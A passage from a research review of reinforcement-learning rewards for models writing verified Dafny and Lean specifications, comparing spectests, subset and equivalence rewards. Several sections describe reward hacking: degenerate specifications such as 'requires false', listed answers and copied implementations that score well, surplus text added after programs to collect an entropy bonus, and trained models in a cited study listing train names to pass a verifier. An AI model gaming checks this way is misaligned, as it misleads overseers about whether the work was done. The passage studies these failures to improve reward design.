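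Another method returns the elements that occur in only one of two arrays. Zeng and colleagues object that its specification doesn't require the elements of the first array to come before those of the second. That order is a side effect of how the program works, and a user might well not want it guaranteed. They don't mention a much worse fault, which is that the specification never requires the result to contain all such elements, so an empty list always satisfies it. The score is the same whether a specification leaves out a harmless detail like the order or a serious requirement like this one.

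*VeriEquivBench* proposes that users resolve ambiguities by talking to the coding agent. That could work when a user is present, but a training reward has to be computed automatically. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) uses a definition that fits these cases better. It calls a postcondition precise if, for each input, the postcondition accepts all the intended outputs and rejects everything else. Both positions of the repeated key could then count as intended outputs. However, it is difficult to know what all the intended outputs are. In practice, the system's test for completeness concentrates on problems with a single intended output. It samples outputs at random and makes small changes to the intended one, looking for wrong outputs that the postcondition accepts.

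### Good specifications that fail the check

Dafny may fail to prove that a specification allows only one output, even when it does. Silva and colleagues ran the check on their 3,910 certified methods. The check succeeded for 453 of the 587 specifications that determine a single output (77%) and for none of the 3,323 that do not, so success was reliable on this data.

Some of the failures come from how the script is written. For example, one method returns a new array containing the squares of the numbers in another array. Its specification determines every element of the new array, but the check still fails because the script creates an arbitrary array without stating that it existed before the call. Dafny therefore can't assume that the call left that array's contents unchanged, and can no longer use earlier facts about them. Silva and colleagues fixed this by calling the method twice on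 equal inputs and asserting that the two results agree. With this and other improvements, they proved 515 of the 587.

The other 72 needed extra proof steps. Dafny failed on half of them within 3.7 seconds, so a longer time limit would probably not have helped. In 59 cases the missing step was a lemma proved by induction, and the median addition was 32 lines. A model in training may therefore get no reward for a complete specification unless it also proves that the specification is complete, which is a separate task from proving that the program satisfies it.

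Timeouts have the same effect. Zeng and colleagues tried to repair a specification for finding the first repeated character in a string. Their first repair failed the check, and when they tried a stricter postcondition, verification timed out.

Silva and colleagues also found that the original script doesn't compare an array if a method both modifies and returns it, which could let weak specifications pass. None of their 3,910 methods exposed this gap, but a model rewarded for passing the check might find it.

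The check is at least fast. It took about two seconds per method, or 2.1 hours in total, compared with 53 seconds per method for the search that combines proofs with mutants. At those rates, 700,000 training outputs would need roughly 400 hours of processing with the check and 10,000 with the search.

### Results on VeriEquivBench

VeriEquivBench contains 2,389 problems, of which 2,174 come from LeetCode. The other 215 belong to a set called TagComp, which Claude 4 Sonnet created by combining tags for topics, data structures and algorithms. In the main task, the model reads a description and writes the program, specification and proof. It gets four attempts per problem.

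Claude 4 Sonnet solved 75.81% of the problems in CloverBench, an older set of simple programs, but none in TagComp. About 74% of its TagComp programs were free of syntax errors, so it failed mostly on verification and specification. GPT-5 earned the equivalence score on 2.65% of the TagComp problems, the highest rate among the models tested, but often by writing a simpler program than the task required.

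Not all existing specifications in older benchmarks pass either. The pass rate was 76.22% for DafnySynthesis, 61.29% for CloverBench and 43.09% for DafnyBench, which was not designed to test completeness. Claude scored higher on CloverBench than the benchmark's own specifications did, helped by having four attempts. Some of the CloverBench specifications that failed may be good ones that Dafny could not prove, or ones that leave a choice open on purpose.

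VeriEquivBench supplies two specifications per problem. Claude wrote the "strong" one, which did not have to verify, from the description alone. The "weak" one comes with code that Dafny accepts. The equivalence score confirmed the strong version for only 7.14% of the LeetCode problems and 7.87% of TagComp, 161 problems in all.

The labels are therefore a poor guide to strength. Among files with a single method, Silva and colleagues certified as weak 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong, and certified as strong 88 of the 1,175 labelled weak. They read ten of those 88 and judged that all ten matched the task. For five of the ten, the version labelled strong had no postcondition. Training a model on these labels would teach it to recognize which step of the pipeline produced a specification.

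The zero is also weak evidence about current models. Zeng and colleagues tested models from 2025 and didn't let them run Dafny to correct their mistakes. The Claude Sonnet 5 agent that supplied Silva and colleagues' missing certificates could run the validator repeatedly, and it found inductive proofs of uniqueness that Dafny had missed. Its task was easier in one respect, though, because the methods came with verified programs.

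### Equivalence as a training reward

In theory, the equivalence score would make a good reward for the program-given setting. In the group of eight where Dafny accepts one complete specification and two weak ones and rejects five strong ones, a reward of 1 for passing both proofs and 0 otherwise gives the complete specification an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. The weak specifications, which still had a positive advantage with spectests, now have a negative one even though they verify.

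But training runs on verified code have used other rewards. Yan and colleagues compare the specification with a reference, Huang and colleagues use tests, and Ma and colleagues keep the specification fixed. Zeng and colleagues trained with the subset reward. They tracked the equivalence score but didn't use it as a reward, and it stayed below about 4% through about 40 steps.

Such a low rate makes the score hard to learn from. If each output has a 2% chance of earning it, about 85% of groups of eight contain no success and give GRPO no training signal. Successes would cluster on the easiest problems, leaving even more groups without one. The narrow precondition is a second problem, because a sample that restricts Max to empty arrays earns the full reward with almost no proof. It may be the only one of the eight to earn the reward, in which case training would strongly reinforce it.

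Equivalence has served as a reward for a related task, translating mathematical problems from English into Lean statements. That task has no program to compare with, so the reward depends on a reference statement that people wrote or reviewed. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 if Lean could derive the generated statement and the reference from each other, and 0 otherwise. To keep the check fast and strict, it allowed only one proof command, "exact?", which searches Lean's library for a result that finishes the proof directly. Each proof also had to use the statement it started from. Otherwise, any two true theorems would count as equivalent, because each can be proved without the other.

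They first fine-tuned models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on translated problems and worked examples of the reasoning, then trained them with GRPO on 5,800 problems. Over 450 steps, the 7B model's average reward rose from 0.232 to 0.347. Its score on three benchmarks, measured with the same check, rose from 25.8% to 30.3%. The fine-tuned model already succeeded on nearly a quarter of its attempts, so it would have had something to learn from in most groups.

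| Model | FormalMATH-Lite | ProverBench | CombiBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B, an earlier specialized model | 35.1% | 13.3% | 2.6% |
| StepFun-Formalizer-7B | 38.3% | 25.1% | 5.2% |
| StepFun-Formalizer-32B | 40.5% | 26.7% | 6.9% |

The differences in this table also reflect the fine-tuning, so the rise of 4.5 percentage points is the better estimate of what the reward added. Even that figure may overstate the improvement in translation. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) found that a check based on "exact?" recognized only 30.9% of the correct translations in a test set, while BEq+, a more thorough check that tries several proof strategies, recognized 48.3%. As with the subset reward, the stricter "exact?" check could push a model to copy the references' phrasing.

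More thorough proof search also risks accepting pairs of statements that are not equivalent. *SemantEq* (2026) assembled 100 such pairs, chosen to test equivalence checks, and BEq+ accepted 54 of them. On an ordinary test set, 95.8% of the pairs that BEq+ accepted were equivalent, so its acceptances are usually correct unless someone looks for its weaknesses. Reinforcement learning can end up searching for those weaknesses, because it reinforces whatever the check accepts.

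*AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) made the reward less sparse. Its 119B model translates a theorem and its proof into Lean, and Lean compares the theorem with a reference. A complete proof earns 0.30 if neither theorem can be derived from the other, 0.60 if only one can, and at least 0.90 if both can. The full system raised the share of theorems translated correctly within four attempts from 15.7% to 36.7%. But it also changed the fine-tuning and the software around the model, so the effect of the graded reward alone is unknown.

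Partial credit of this kind would not work for the equivalence score for programs. "Ensures true" passes the first proof and "ensures false" passes the second, so giving half credit for passing either proof would reward a useless specification. Partial credit would have to come from another measure, such as the share of spectests that a verified specification rejects, with the equivalence score added as a bonus.

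## How do these rewards change what trained models write?

The most direct evidence comes from Huang and colleagues' comparison of spectests with the subset reward. They took four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, that Yan and colleagues had already fine-tuned on Dafny, and trained each one twice on the same 4,396 programs, once with each reward. The rewards differed only in the final 0.50, which depended on spectests in one and on the all-or-nothing comparison with the reference in the other.

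The table shows the results on 232 DafnyComp programs, averaged over eight outputs per program. Neither training run included these programs. Each cell gives the result for the fine-tuned model first, then for the model trained with the subset reward, then for the model trained with spectests.

| Model size | Verified | Spectests rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.19% / 2.86% / 3.61% | 16.73% / 16.96% / 18.99% | 0.00% / 0.16% / 0.22% |
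| 1.5B | 1.72% / 3.07% / 4.42% | 17.80% / 19.51% / 22.24% | 0.11% / 0.43% / 0.59% |
| 3B | 3.77% / 6.63% / 8.03% | 17.14% / 17.82% / 22.69% | 2.32% / 2.59% / 3.45% |
| 7B | 5.44% / 7.81% / 10.40% | 18.15% / 17.58% / 24.30% | 2.93% / 3.02% / 5.87% |

The spectest model is ahead on every measure at every size. Its lead over the subset model in spectests rejected grows from 2.0 percentage points at 0.5B to 6.7 at 7B.

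The 7B models did better with eight attempts per program. In the next table, a program counts as verified if at least one of its eight outputs verifies. The rejection rate row presumably uses each program's best output, since that measure isn't pass or fail.

| 7B, eight attempts | Fine-tuned | Subset reward | Spectests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 11.21% (26 programs) | 14.22% (33) | 16.81% (39) |
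| Spectests rejected | 21.35% | 19.98% | 27.00% |
| At least as strong as the reference | 6.47% (15 programs) | 7.76% (18) | 9.05% (21) |

The abstract of *SpecRL* describes these results as improvements of 49.96% in verification and 26.46% in completeness, its term for the rejection rate, over fine-tuning. Both figures are relative. In absolute terms, the spectest model verified 13 more programs than the fine-tuned model and still failed on five in six programs. The fine-tuned model with eight attempts verified slightly more programs than the spectest model did with one.

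Huang and colleagues also ran the comparison on 107 programs from DafnyBench and report that spectests improved both measures there. DafnyBench may be a weaker test of generalization, because general-purpose models may have seen its programs. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4o did about as well on DafnyBench as their fine-tuned 14B model, but GPT-4o rarely wrote specifications that verified on the new programs Yan's team had generated.

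### Stronger specifications or fewer compilation errors

These average rejection rates also reflect how many outputs compile, which rose under both rewards. At 7B, the share of outputs that compiled rose from 67% to about 78% in both runs. Dividing the average rejection rate by that share gives the rate among outputs that compiled:

| Model size | Fine-tuned | Subset reward | Spectests |
|---|---|---|---|
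| 0.5B | 27.8% | 22.0% | 24.8% |
| 1.5B | 26.8% | 25.0% | 28.5% |
| 3B | 24.6% | 22.7% | 28.5% |
| 7B | 27.1% | 22.5% | 31.0% |

By this calculation, training with the subset reward weakened the specifications at all four sizes, while training with the spectests reward strengthened them at every size except the smallest. Some of the drop may come from harder programs that began to compile only after training. But that would not explain the difference between the two rewards, because compilation rates after training with each were within about one point of each other.

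Huang and colleagues suggest that the subset reward quickly saturates, meaning that the model soon earns it wherever it can and further training can't raise it. The specifications could be weakening for a related reason. If every sample in a group fails the comparison with the reference, or every verified sample passes it, then the samples' rewards differ only by whether they compile and verify. For those groups, the subset reward works like a verification reward, which favours weak specifications.

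### Winning on the other reward's measure

Surprisingly, the 7B spectest model wrote specifications at least as strong as the reference almost twice as often (5.87%) as the subset model (3.02%), which was trained to do exactly that. The subset model barely improved on the fine-tuned model (2.93%).

Two differences explain the gap. Dafny accepted more of the spectest model's outputs than the subset model's, 10.40% against 7.81%. A larger share of the spectest model's accepted outputs also matched the reference, 56% against 39%, assuming that all specifications that match the reference are accepted, as they are in *Re:Form*. That share is 54% for the fine-tuned model, so training with spectests kept the strength of accepted specifications roughly constant while more outputs passed.

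Partial credit probably helped, because spectests can reward a model for adding one missing clause even when another is still missing. Training can then make these partly improved specifications common, which makes samples with every clause more likely. A good specification with unusual phrasing can also earn the spectest reward even if Dafny would fail to prove that it implies the reference.

Huang and colleagues take this result as evidence that the gains reflect more than a bias copied from the source specifications into the tests. The result also helps address the concern that the model merely learned to reject the kind of wrong output the test generator tends to produce, because the comparison with the reference relies on proofs and covers every input.

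This result rests on small numbers, however. At 7B, about 109 of the spectest model's 1,856 outputs matched or beat the reference, compared with 56 for the subset model. Those outputs came from 21 and 18 programs, respectively, so most of the spectest model's advantage came from succeeding more often per program, in an average of about five of eight outputs instead of three. At 1.5B, the spectest model had 11 such outputs and the subset model had 8.

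### How stronger specifications can help a program verify

Huang and colleagues attribute the higher verification rates to DafnyComp's chained methods, whose callers benefit from stronger specifications. Here is a small example:

```
method CountDigits(n: nat) returns (c: int)
  ensures c >= 0                  // body omitted

method MeanDigit(n: nat, total: int) returns (q: int)
{
  var c := CountDigits(n);
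  q := total / c;
}
```

Even if the body of CountDigits never returns 0, Dafny rejects MeanDigit because the specification of CountDigits allows 0 and dividing by 0 is a runtime error. Changing the postcondition of CountDigits to "c >= 1" fixes this, even though MeanDigit has no postcondition of its own. So in a chained program, giving a method the weakest specification isn't always the easiest way to get the whole file accepted.

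The experiments give little support for this mechanism as an explanation of the gains, although the mechanism is real. The pipeline builds spectests for only one method per file, so the reward does not directly measure the strength of the other methods' specifications. In the 1.5B run without any reward for strength, Dafny accepted 77 outputs, compared with 82 for the spectest model and 57 for the subset model. At this size, the spectest model leads the subset model mostly because the subset reward made verification less frequent. The subset reward also added little strength, as its model rejected 19.51% of the spectests, compared with 19.11% for the run with no reward for strength.

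There is no run of this kind at 7B, where both leads are larger, so stronger specifications may contribute more there.

### The findItem example

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the rewards with a method called findItem. It searches a list for an item with a given name and returns a Boolean, found. An item matches if it is not null and its name equals the search name. With "Match(i)" as shorthand for that condition, the three specifications amount to:

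```
// reference
ensures found ==> exists i :: 0 <= i < |head.items| && Match(i)

// subset model: a second guarantee, for the first item only
ensures |head.items| > 0 && Match(0) ==> found

// spectest model: the implication runs both ways
ensures found <==> exists i :: 0 <= i < |head.items| && Match(i)
```

The reference specification requires that any match the method reports be real. It doesn't require the method to report every match, so it allows a method that always returns "false". The subset model's specification keeps the reference's guarantee and also requires the method to report a match if there is one in the first position. The spectest model's specification replaces the one-way implication with a two-way one, so the method must report a match wherever it occurs.

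The method has eight spectests. In two of them, the wrong output indicates a false match, and in the other six it fails to indicate a real match.

| Specification | False match (2 tests) | Missed match in first position (3) | Missed match later (3) | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2/8 |
| Subset model | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5/8 |
| Spectest model | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8/8 |

If all three verify, the spectest reward gives them 0.625, 0.81 and 1. The subset reward gives each of them 1, because each is at least as strong as the reference. Once the model can reliably write the reference's own clause, it earns no more from the subset reward by writing the others.

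That explains why the subset model stopped short of the full guarantee. It doesn't explain why the model went beyond the reference at all, since the clause about the first item earned no extra reward. The fine-tuned model may already have written that clause occasionally. Each specification here is also one output out of many, from an example chosen for the paper, so the comparison shows what each reward can distinguish but not how often the models differ in this way.

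### A rebuilt baseline and a familiar test

Huang and colleagues trained the subset model in this comparison themselves, rebuilding Yan and colleagues' reward inside their own training setup. The two runs differ only in the last part of the reward, which makes the comparison clean. But the setup differs from the original. They sampled eight outputs per program instead of four, used smaller batches and a much weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, and describe no entropy bonus, the term that keeps outputs varied in the main version of *Re:Form*.

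The subset reward looks better in the original results. On programs similar to the training data, the original 7B model's spec superiority rate rose by about 22 percentage points. On DafnyComp, the original 14B model gained 3 points, while the rebuilt 7B model's score barely changed. The comparison may therefore understate what the subset reward can achieve with settings chosen for it. These results don't prove that the baseline is too weak, because the model sizes, test programs and settings all differ.

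The main measure of strength also resembles one of the two rewards, because the spectests used for evaluation come from the same pipeline and language models as those used in training, though they cover different programs. Part of the gain could come from false specifications, as in the run without verification. At 7B, specifications that Dafny did not accept account for at least 57% of the spectest model's rejection rate.

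A different problem is that comparison with the reference can reject sensible specifications. Yan and colleagues give an example from a program that handles weather data. The reference requires every value in a record, including humidity and pressure, to be at least -273.15. The model's specification required humidity and pressure to be at least 0, and it failed because it excludes records with negative humidity, which the reference allows. They count it as weak, and by the formal definition it is, but most people would probably prefer it. They also report that the failures they classed as weak include cases where the comparison itself did not parse.

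Neither measure shows how many specifications are complete. Silva and colleagues' certificates could show this for many of the accepted outputs, and would probably be more reliable than human review of the specifications. On DafnySynthesis, where people had labelled the specifications as strong or weak, the certificates contradicted 20 labels. In 19 of those cases, a person had labelled a weak specification as strong.

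Huang and colleagues also compared their models with much larger general-purpose ones, giving each the same prompt and number of samples.

| Model, one attempt | Verified | Spectests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.00% | 13.53% |
| Qwen3-Max | 9.70% | 18.78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.10% | 19.60% |
| 7B, fine-tuned only | 5.44% | 18.15% |
| 7B, spectests | 10.40% | 24.30% |

The 7B model rejected more spectests than any of the larger models, while GPT-5.1's output verified slightly more often. With eight attempts, GPT-5.1 widened its lead in verification to 22.84% against 16.81% and nearly closed the gap in spectests rejected. Much of the small model's advantage came from fine-tuning, which had already brought its rejection rate close to Qwen3-Max's. The larger models date from 2025 and could not run Dafny and repair their errors, so the table is weak evidence of what current coding agents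 can do.

There is also little other work to check these results against. In their survey of research on language models and verifiers, Ma and colleagues call reinforcement learning on program verifiers "newer and thinner" than the work around it. Both experiments that reward specification strength in the program-given setting use Qwen2.5 models of at most 14 billion parameters that write only Dafny, and both rely on data from the same project.

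### Guarantees that the fine-tuned model had not written

Success rates do not show whether a reward teaches a model to write anything new or only to write its better specifications more often. To find out, Yan and colleagues sampled the fine-tuned 3B model 128 times on each program and compared those outputs with what the model wrote after reinforcement learning.

Some of the change came from combining postconditions the model could already write. In one example, the fine-tuned model had written each of several provable postconditions in at least one of its 128 outputs, but no output contained all of them. After training with the subset reward, the model put them all in a single specification. The paper suggests that fine-tuning had tied the postconditions into a few fixed combinations.

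They also looked for postconditions that go beyond recombination. Their test gathers all the postconditions from the 128 fine-tuned outputs and asks whether the new one rules out anything that the whole collection allows:

```
SFT_all ∧ GEN_pre  ⇔  SFT_all ∧ GEN_pre ∧ GEN_post
```

Here SFT_all is the collection from the fine-tuned model, and GEN_pre and GEN_post are the new precondition and postcondition. If the two sides are equivalent, the new postcondition adds nothing, so this test excludes rephrasings, trivial clauses, and postconditions that only restate the precondition. The main model wrote a novel postcondition in at least one of 128 outputs for about 8% of programs, compared with over 17% for a variant trained without the verification reward. The variant's outputs passed verification somewhat less often than the main model's but still more often than the fine-tuned model's.

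The best example comes from a method called ApplyFading, which multiplies each number in a list by a factor and returns the results as complex numbers. The trained model's postconditions guarantee that the output has the same length as the input, and that the first component of each complex number equals the matching input times the factor, which is either k or 4 depending on a setting. The second guarantee states what the method calculates, which none of the fine-tuned model's postconditions did. According to a note in the listing, however, the fine-tuned model had already written the same formula as a loop invariant, which helps the proof but isn't visible to callers. The trained model's improvement was to make the formula a guarantee that callers can use. The specification is still incomplete, because the program also sets the second component of each complex number to 0 and no clause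 guarantees this.

The other three printed examples of novelty are less impressive because they are proof annotations, which do not strengthen the specification. One is a loop invariant in a method that counts "problem students". The method's postconditions guarantee only that the count lies between zero and the number of enrolments, so a caller learns nothing about which students are counted. The other two examples are a clause listing what a loop may modify and a clause showing that a loop terminates.

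The 8% figure could also be too high or too low. If Dafny fails to prove an equivalence that holds, an old guarantee counts as new. If the collection includes a false postcondition from one of the 128 outputs, that postcondition can rule out too much and make a new guarantee count as old.

Yan and colleagues argue that this exploration is the source of their models' improvement, because the rate of novel postconditions correlates strongly with the spec superiority rate (0.86 to 0.97, depending on the model). But each point in that correlation is a group of outputs. If the groups differ in size, as they do in the paper's other plots, both rates rise with group size because a larger group has more chances to contain a success. A correlation across programs would be more convincing.

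A trained model was also given six small methods based on common Python bugs, and it wrote nontrivial specifications or invariants for all six. For an absolute value method that wrongly returned its input unchanged, it wrote a specification guaranteeing a non-negative result, so Dafny rejected the program. This is useful for finding bugs, but in training the same output would have lost the verification reward. For a method that divides 100 by x, the model correctly required x to be nonzero but also required 100 to be divisible by x. The program works for x = 3, so the second requirement needlessly weakens the specification. Without the fine-tuned model's answers to the same six problems, we can't tell which of these behaviors came from the reward.

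### Text after the end of the program

The main version of *Re:Form* includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many possible next words instead of settling on one. The share of outputs that continued past the end of a complete Dafny program rose from about 1% after fine-tuning to about 80% with the bonus, a change unrelated to specifications.

The model probably adds variety after the program because an unusual word inside the program can break the syntax or the proof. If the grader ignores the extra text, the model can write almost anything there and still collect the bonus. In one case, it added a comment saying that the program prints "Hello World!". The extra text can't serve as reasoning, because the model writes it after the answer.

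Yan and colleagues kept the bonus because it also produced useful variety. Without it, the trained model could not beat the best result that the fine-tuned model reached in 16 attempts. They also measured how much the postconditions varied in meaning, using a separate model that represents each one as a vector. Across 128 outputs, the variety score was 5,700 after fine-tuning and about 5,490 under the subset reward alone. With the bonus and a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, it was 5,760, a gain of about 1% over fine-tuning. A bonus that applied only up to the end of the program might achieve the same gain without the surplus text.

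## Which bad specifications still score well?

Each reward term misses some bad specifications, and different terms miss different ones. Six specifications of Max show where they disagree. Four are familiar: "ensures true", "requires false", the half-specification that requires only a result at least as large as every element, and the full specification. Another lists the right answers for two particular arrays:

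```
ensures a[..] == [] ==> m == -1
ensures a[..] == [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] ==> m == 5
```

The last one calls a function copied from the implementation:

```
function Run(a: array<nat>, i: int): int
  requires 0 <= i <= a.Length
  reads a
{
  if i == 0 then -1
  else if i == 1 then a[0]
  else if a[i-1] > Run(a, i-1) then a[i-1]
  else Run(a, i-1)
}

method Max(a: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
  ensures m == Run(a, a.Length)
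```

Run(a, i) is the value of m once the program has looked at the first i elements.

In the table, the subset reward uses the half-specification as its reference, and the spectests are the four that Huang and colleagues publish. The mutants are three faulty versions of Max: one returns 0 for an empty array, one reverses the comparison and finds the smallest element, and one stores a[i] + 1 instead of a[i]. A specification rules out a mutant if the mutant violates it on some input, regardless of the proof annotations.

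| Specification of Max | Dafny accepts | Subset reward | Spectests rejected | Mutants ruled out | Equivalence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ensures true` | yes | no | 0/4 | 0/3 | no |
| `requires false` | yes | no | 0/4 | 0/3 | yes |
| at least every element | yes | yes | 1/4 | 1/3 | no |
| answers for two arrays | yes | no | 4/4 | 2/3 | no |
| copied function | yes | no, without a lemma | 4/4 | 3/3 | yes |
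| full specification | yes | yes | 4/4 | 3/3 | yes |

These entries follow from the definitions, assuming suitable proof annotations. None comes from a training run.

"Requires false" gets the equivalence score because it excludes every input, and the half-specification gets the subset reward because it is the reference.

The list of answers would earn *SpecRL*'s full reward of 1, because the four spectests use only the two arrays it covers. The half-specification would earn 0.625, even though it constrains the result for every non-empty array. The list also rules out more mutants than the half-specification. It misses the one that stores a[i] + 1 only because that mutant happens to return the listed answer, 5, for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5].

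With one more line, the list earns the equivalence score too:

```
requires a[..] == [] || a[..] == [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]
```

Now the specification allows exactly one output for every input it covers, and it still rejects all four spectests. A reward that combined verification, these spectests and the equivalence score would give it the maximum score. The subset reward would give it less than the maximum, because the reference specification covers every array.

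### Copying the implementation

The copied function loses only the subset reward. It should earn that reward too, because m = Run(a, a.Length) implies that m is at least as large as every element. But proving this requires induction over the array, which Dafny is unlikely to manage here without a lemma.

The other proofs are easy. To verify the program, Dafny needs the bounds on i and one other invariant, "m == Run(a, i)". Each pass through the loop matches one step of the function. The full specification needs separate invariants for membership and for the upper bound. To show that the copied specification allows only one output, Dafny only has to prove that two numbers are equal if both equal Run(a, a.Length).

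Strong specifications have been hard to train for mainly because their proofs fail more often, and copying removes much of that difficulty. The copied function and the full specification both reject every spectest, so whichever verifies more often earns more reward under *SpecRL*. Huang and colleagues give no reward to outputs that change the program, but they mention no rule against adding a function.

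The copied specification describes the program completely, but it gives no account of the program's purpose that is independent of the code. Suppose the programmer had reversed the comparison by mistake, so that Max found the smallest element. The copy would reverse it too. Dafny would accept the copy, which would get the equivalence score and reject every spectest, since spectests take their correct answers from the program. The full specification would fail to verify, which would alert someone to the bug, but the model would lose its reward.

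A copy can also be less useful to callers than the half-specification, even though it is logically stronger. A method that calls Max on a non-empty array and asserts that the result is at least a[0] will probably fail to verify with the copy, because Dafny has to prove a fact about Run by induction. With the half-specification, the assertion follows immediately.

The subset reward's dependence on what Dafny can prove helps here. To earn the reward, a model could add a postcondition to Run guaranteeing that its value is at least as large as the elements it has covered, which Dafny can prove by following the recursion. The specification would then contain a fact that callers can use and that could expose a bug. This works only if the reference specification states such a fact. If the reference is itself a copy of the code, the subset reward encourages copying.

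### Copies in practice

The clearest example of a trained model's postcondition copying the code is the one for ApplyFading, which Yan and colleagues present as a novel specification. The code computes the factor for each input as "if selective then k else 4.0", and the postcondition repeats that expression almost word for word. The guarantee is still useful, and there may be no better way to specify such a short calculation, but it can't be used to check whether 4.0 was the right number.

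A prompted model wrote a specification closer to Run. Zeng and colleagues print a solution by Claude to a problem about counting the possible brackets of a chess tournament. The program solves the wrong problem, but the specification describes the program exactly. The program starts at 1 and doubles it once for each player after the first. The postcondition requires the result to equal exponential(2, |players| − 1), where "exponential" is a recursive function that also multiplies by the base once per step.

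Models tended to copy the function into its specification even before anyone rewarded them for strong specifications. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, 2023) asked models including GPT-4 to write postconditions as ordinary program assertions, and the models often tried to reproduce the whole function. For a method that replaces spaces in a string, one such attempt was wrong, while the simpler postcondition that the result contains no spaces was correct but incomplete. Unless warned against it in the prompt, the models also tended to write tests of individual inputs. Since GRPO reinforces outputs that a model already produces, training could plausibly lead to both copying the function and listing answers for individual inputs.

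### The cost of banning recursion

Zeng and colleagues told Claude to write the "strong" specifications for VeriEquivBench in first-order logic only, without recursive or dynamic-programming-style definitions. (Dynamic programming builds an answer from stored answers to smaller problems.) They wanted the specifications to describe what a result must satisfy without revealing how to compute it. Their prompt for complete solutions doesn't prohibit such definitions, which is why "exponential" could appear in one of those solutions.

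A ban like this would exclude Run without affecting the full specification of Max. But for some programs, a recursive definition is the natural way to state what the program should do. The Fibonacci numbers are defined by recursion, and the code to be checked is a loop that computes them. Dafny has no built-in operator for powers, so even 2ⁿ needs a definition. The problem is common. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) found that models often tried to use sums, products and counts that the verifier did not support directly, and which people have to restate in inductive steps.

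Banning recursion alone would also leave a way to copy the loop:

```
ensures a.Length > 0 ==> exists s: seq<int> ::
  |s| == a.Length && s[0] == a[0] && m == s[|s| - 1] &&
  forall i :: 1 <= i < |s| ==>
    s[i] == (if a[i] > s[i-1] then a[i] else s[i-1])
```

The sequence s holds the successive values of m, so this is Run without the recursion. That may be why the ban also covers dynamic-programming-style definitions. The ban is clear enough as an instruction in a prompt, but a reward would need a program to recognize such definitions. A rule against clauses that relate neighbouring elements would be too broad, because it would also exclude the usual way to say an array is sorted.

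The version with `s` also conflicts with spectests, which require an executable specification. Dafny can execute `Run` on any array, but it can't execute the version with `s` because it would have to search through all possible sequences. A model that avoids recursion this way therefore loses its credit for rejecting spectests.

Thakur and colleagues imposed a similar rule on CLEVER, requiring specifications that Lean cannot evaluate by computation. They worried about copying in the other direction, from a given specification into the program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) observed this kind of copying in a trained model. Some of CLEVER's harder specifications took over an hour to write. Thakur and colleagues left out the MD5 checksum problem, partly because Lean lacked a suitable library and partly because any specification of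 MD5 has to describe the exact computation.

Rewriting a specification to meet this rule can also weaken it. One task asks whether a list is a palindrome with a sum of at most w. In the paper's illustration, a single two-way implication becomes four one-way implications, two of which only restate the other two. Together they require only that both conditions hold whenever the answer is "yes", so a program that always answers "no" would satisfy them. The rule also doesn't always prevent copying. In *WybeCoder*, which describes a system that writes and proves code for given specifications, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) point out that the recursive function is still easy to recover from CLEVER's non-computable definition of the Fibonacci numbers.

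They allow such specifications but require the program to use loops and assignments, so the proof has to connect two different ways of computing the answer. This suits their task, but it would not exclude Run, because Max already uses a loop and Run does not.

Only about 7% of Zeng and colleagues' strong specifications earned the equivalence score, but they had no comparison set written without the ban, so its effect on that figure is unknown. A blanket ban seems like a poor choice for a training reward, because it would penalize good specifications of sums and powers, and a model could still copy any method whose result is a single expression, as it did with ApplyFading.

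### Listing cases instead of finding a rule

The list of answers for Max is invented, but trained models have done something similar in logic puzzles. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model has to find a logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car".

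The ordinary verifier applies the model's answer to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether it gets their directions right. An answer that only lists the eastbound trains by name passes, though it contains no rule. Helff and colleagues checked each answer again on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car had a new name but the same properties. Renaming breaks a list of names but not a real rule, so they counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the renamed one.

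| Model | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on the 250 hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

On these puzzles, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% with the ordinary verifier instead of 3%. Shortcuts were rare on easy puzzles and, for GPT-5 mini, became more common with more reasoning effort.

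Some of the lists were indirect. GPT-5 wrote a rule that a train goes east if it has one of several named cars. Each car belongs to one train, so the rule is still a list of trains, but a filter that checks only for explicit lists would miss it.

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models that had not been trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The comparison is suggestive at best, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models that did have this training also produced no shortcuts.

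Their training experiment is much better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7B OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the ordinary verifier and the other on the renamed puzzles. With the ordinary verifier, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept rising while the renamed one levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the model rewarded on the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. They ran each setup only once, but the verifier was the only difference between them.

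### Would spectests have the same effect?

A finite set of spectests has the same basic weakness, because it can't distinguish a rule from a list that covers the tested inputs. But listing is much harder for a model trained with *SpecRL*, because Huang and colleagues show it only the program, while the train puzzles' prompt includes every case the verifier will check, with its answer. To benefit from a list, the *SpecRL* model would have to guess the test inputs, work out the outputs and get Dafny to prove them.

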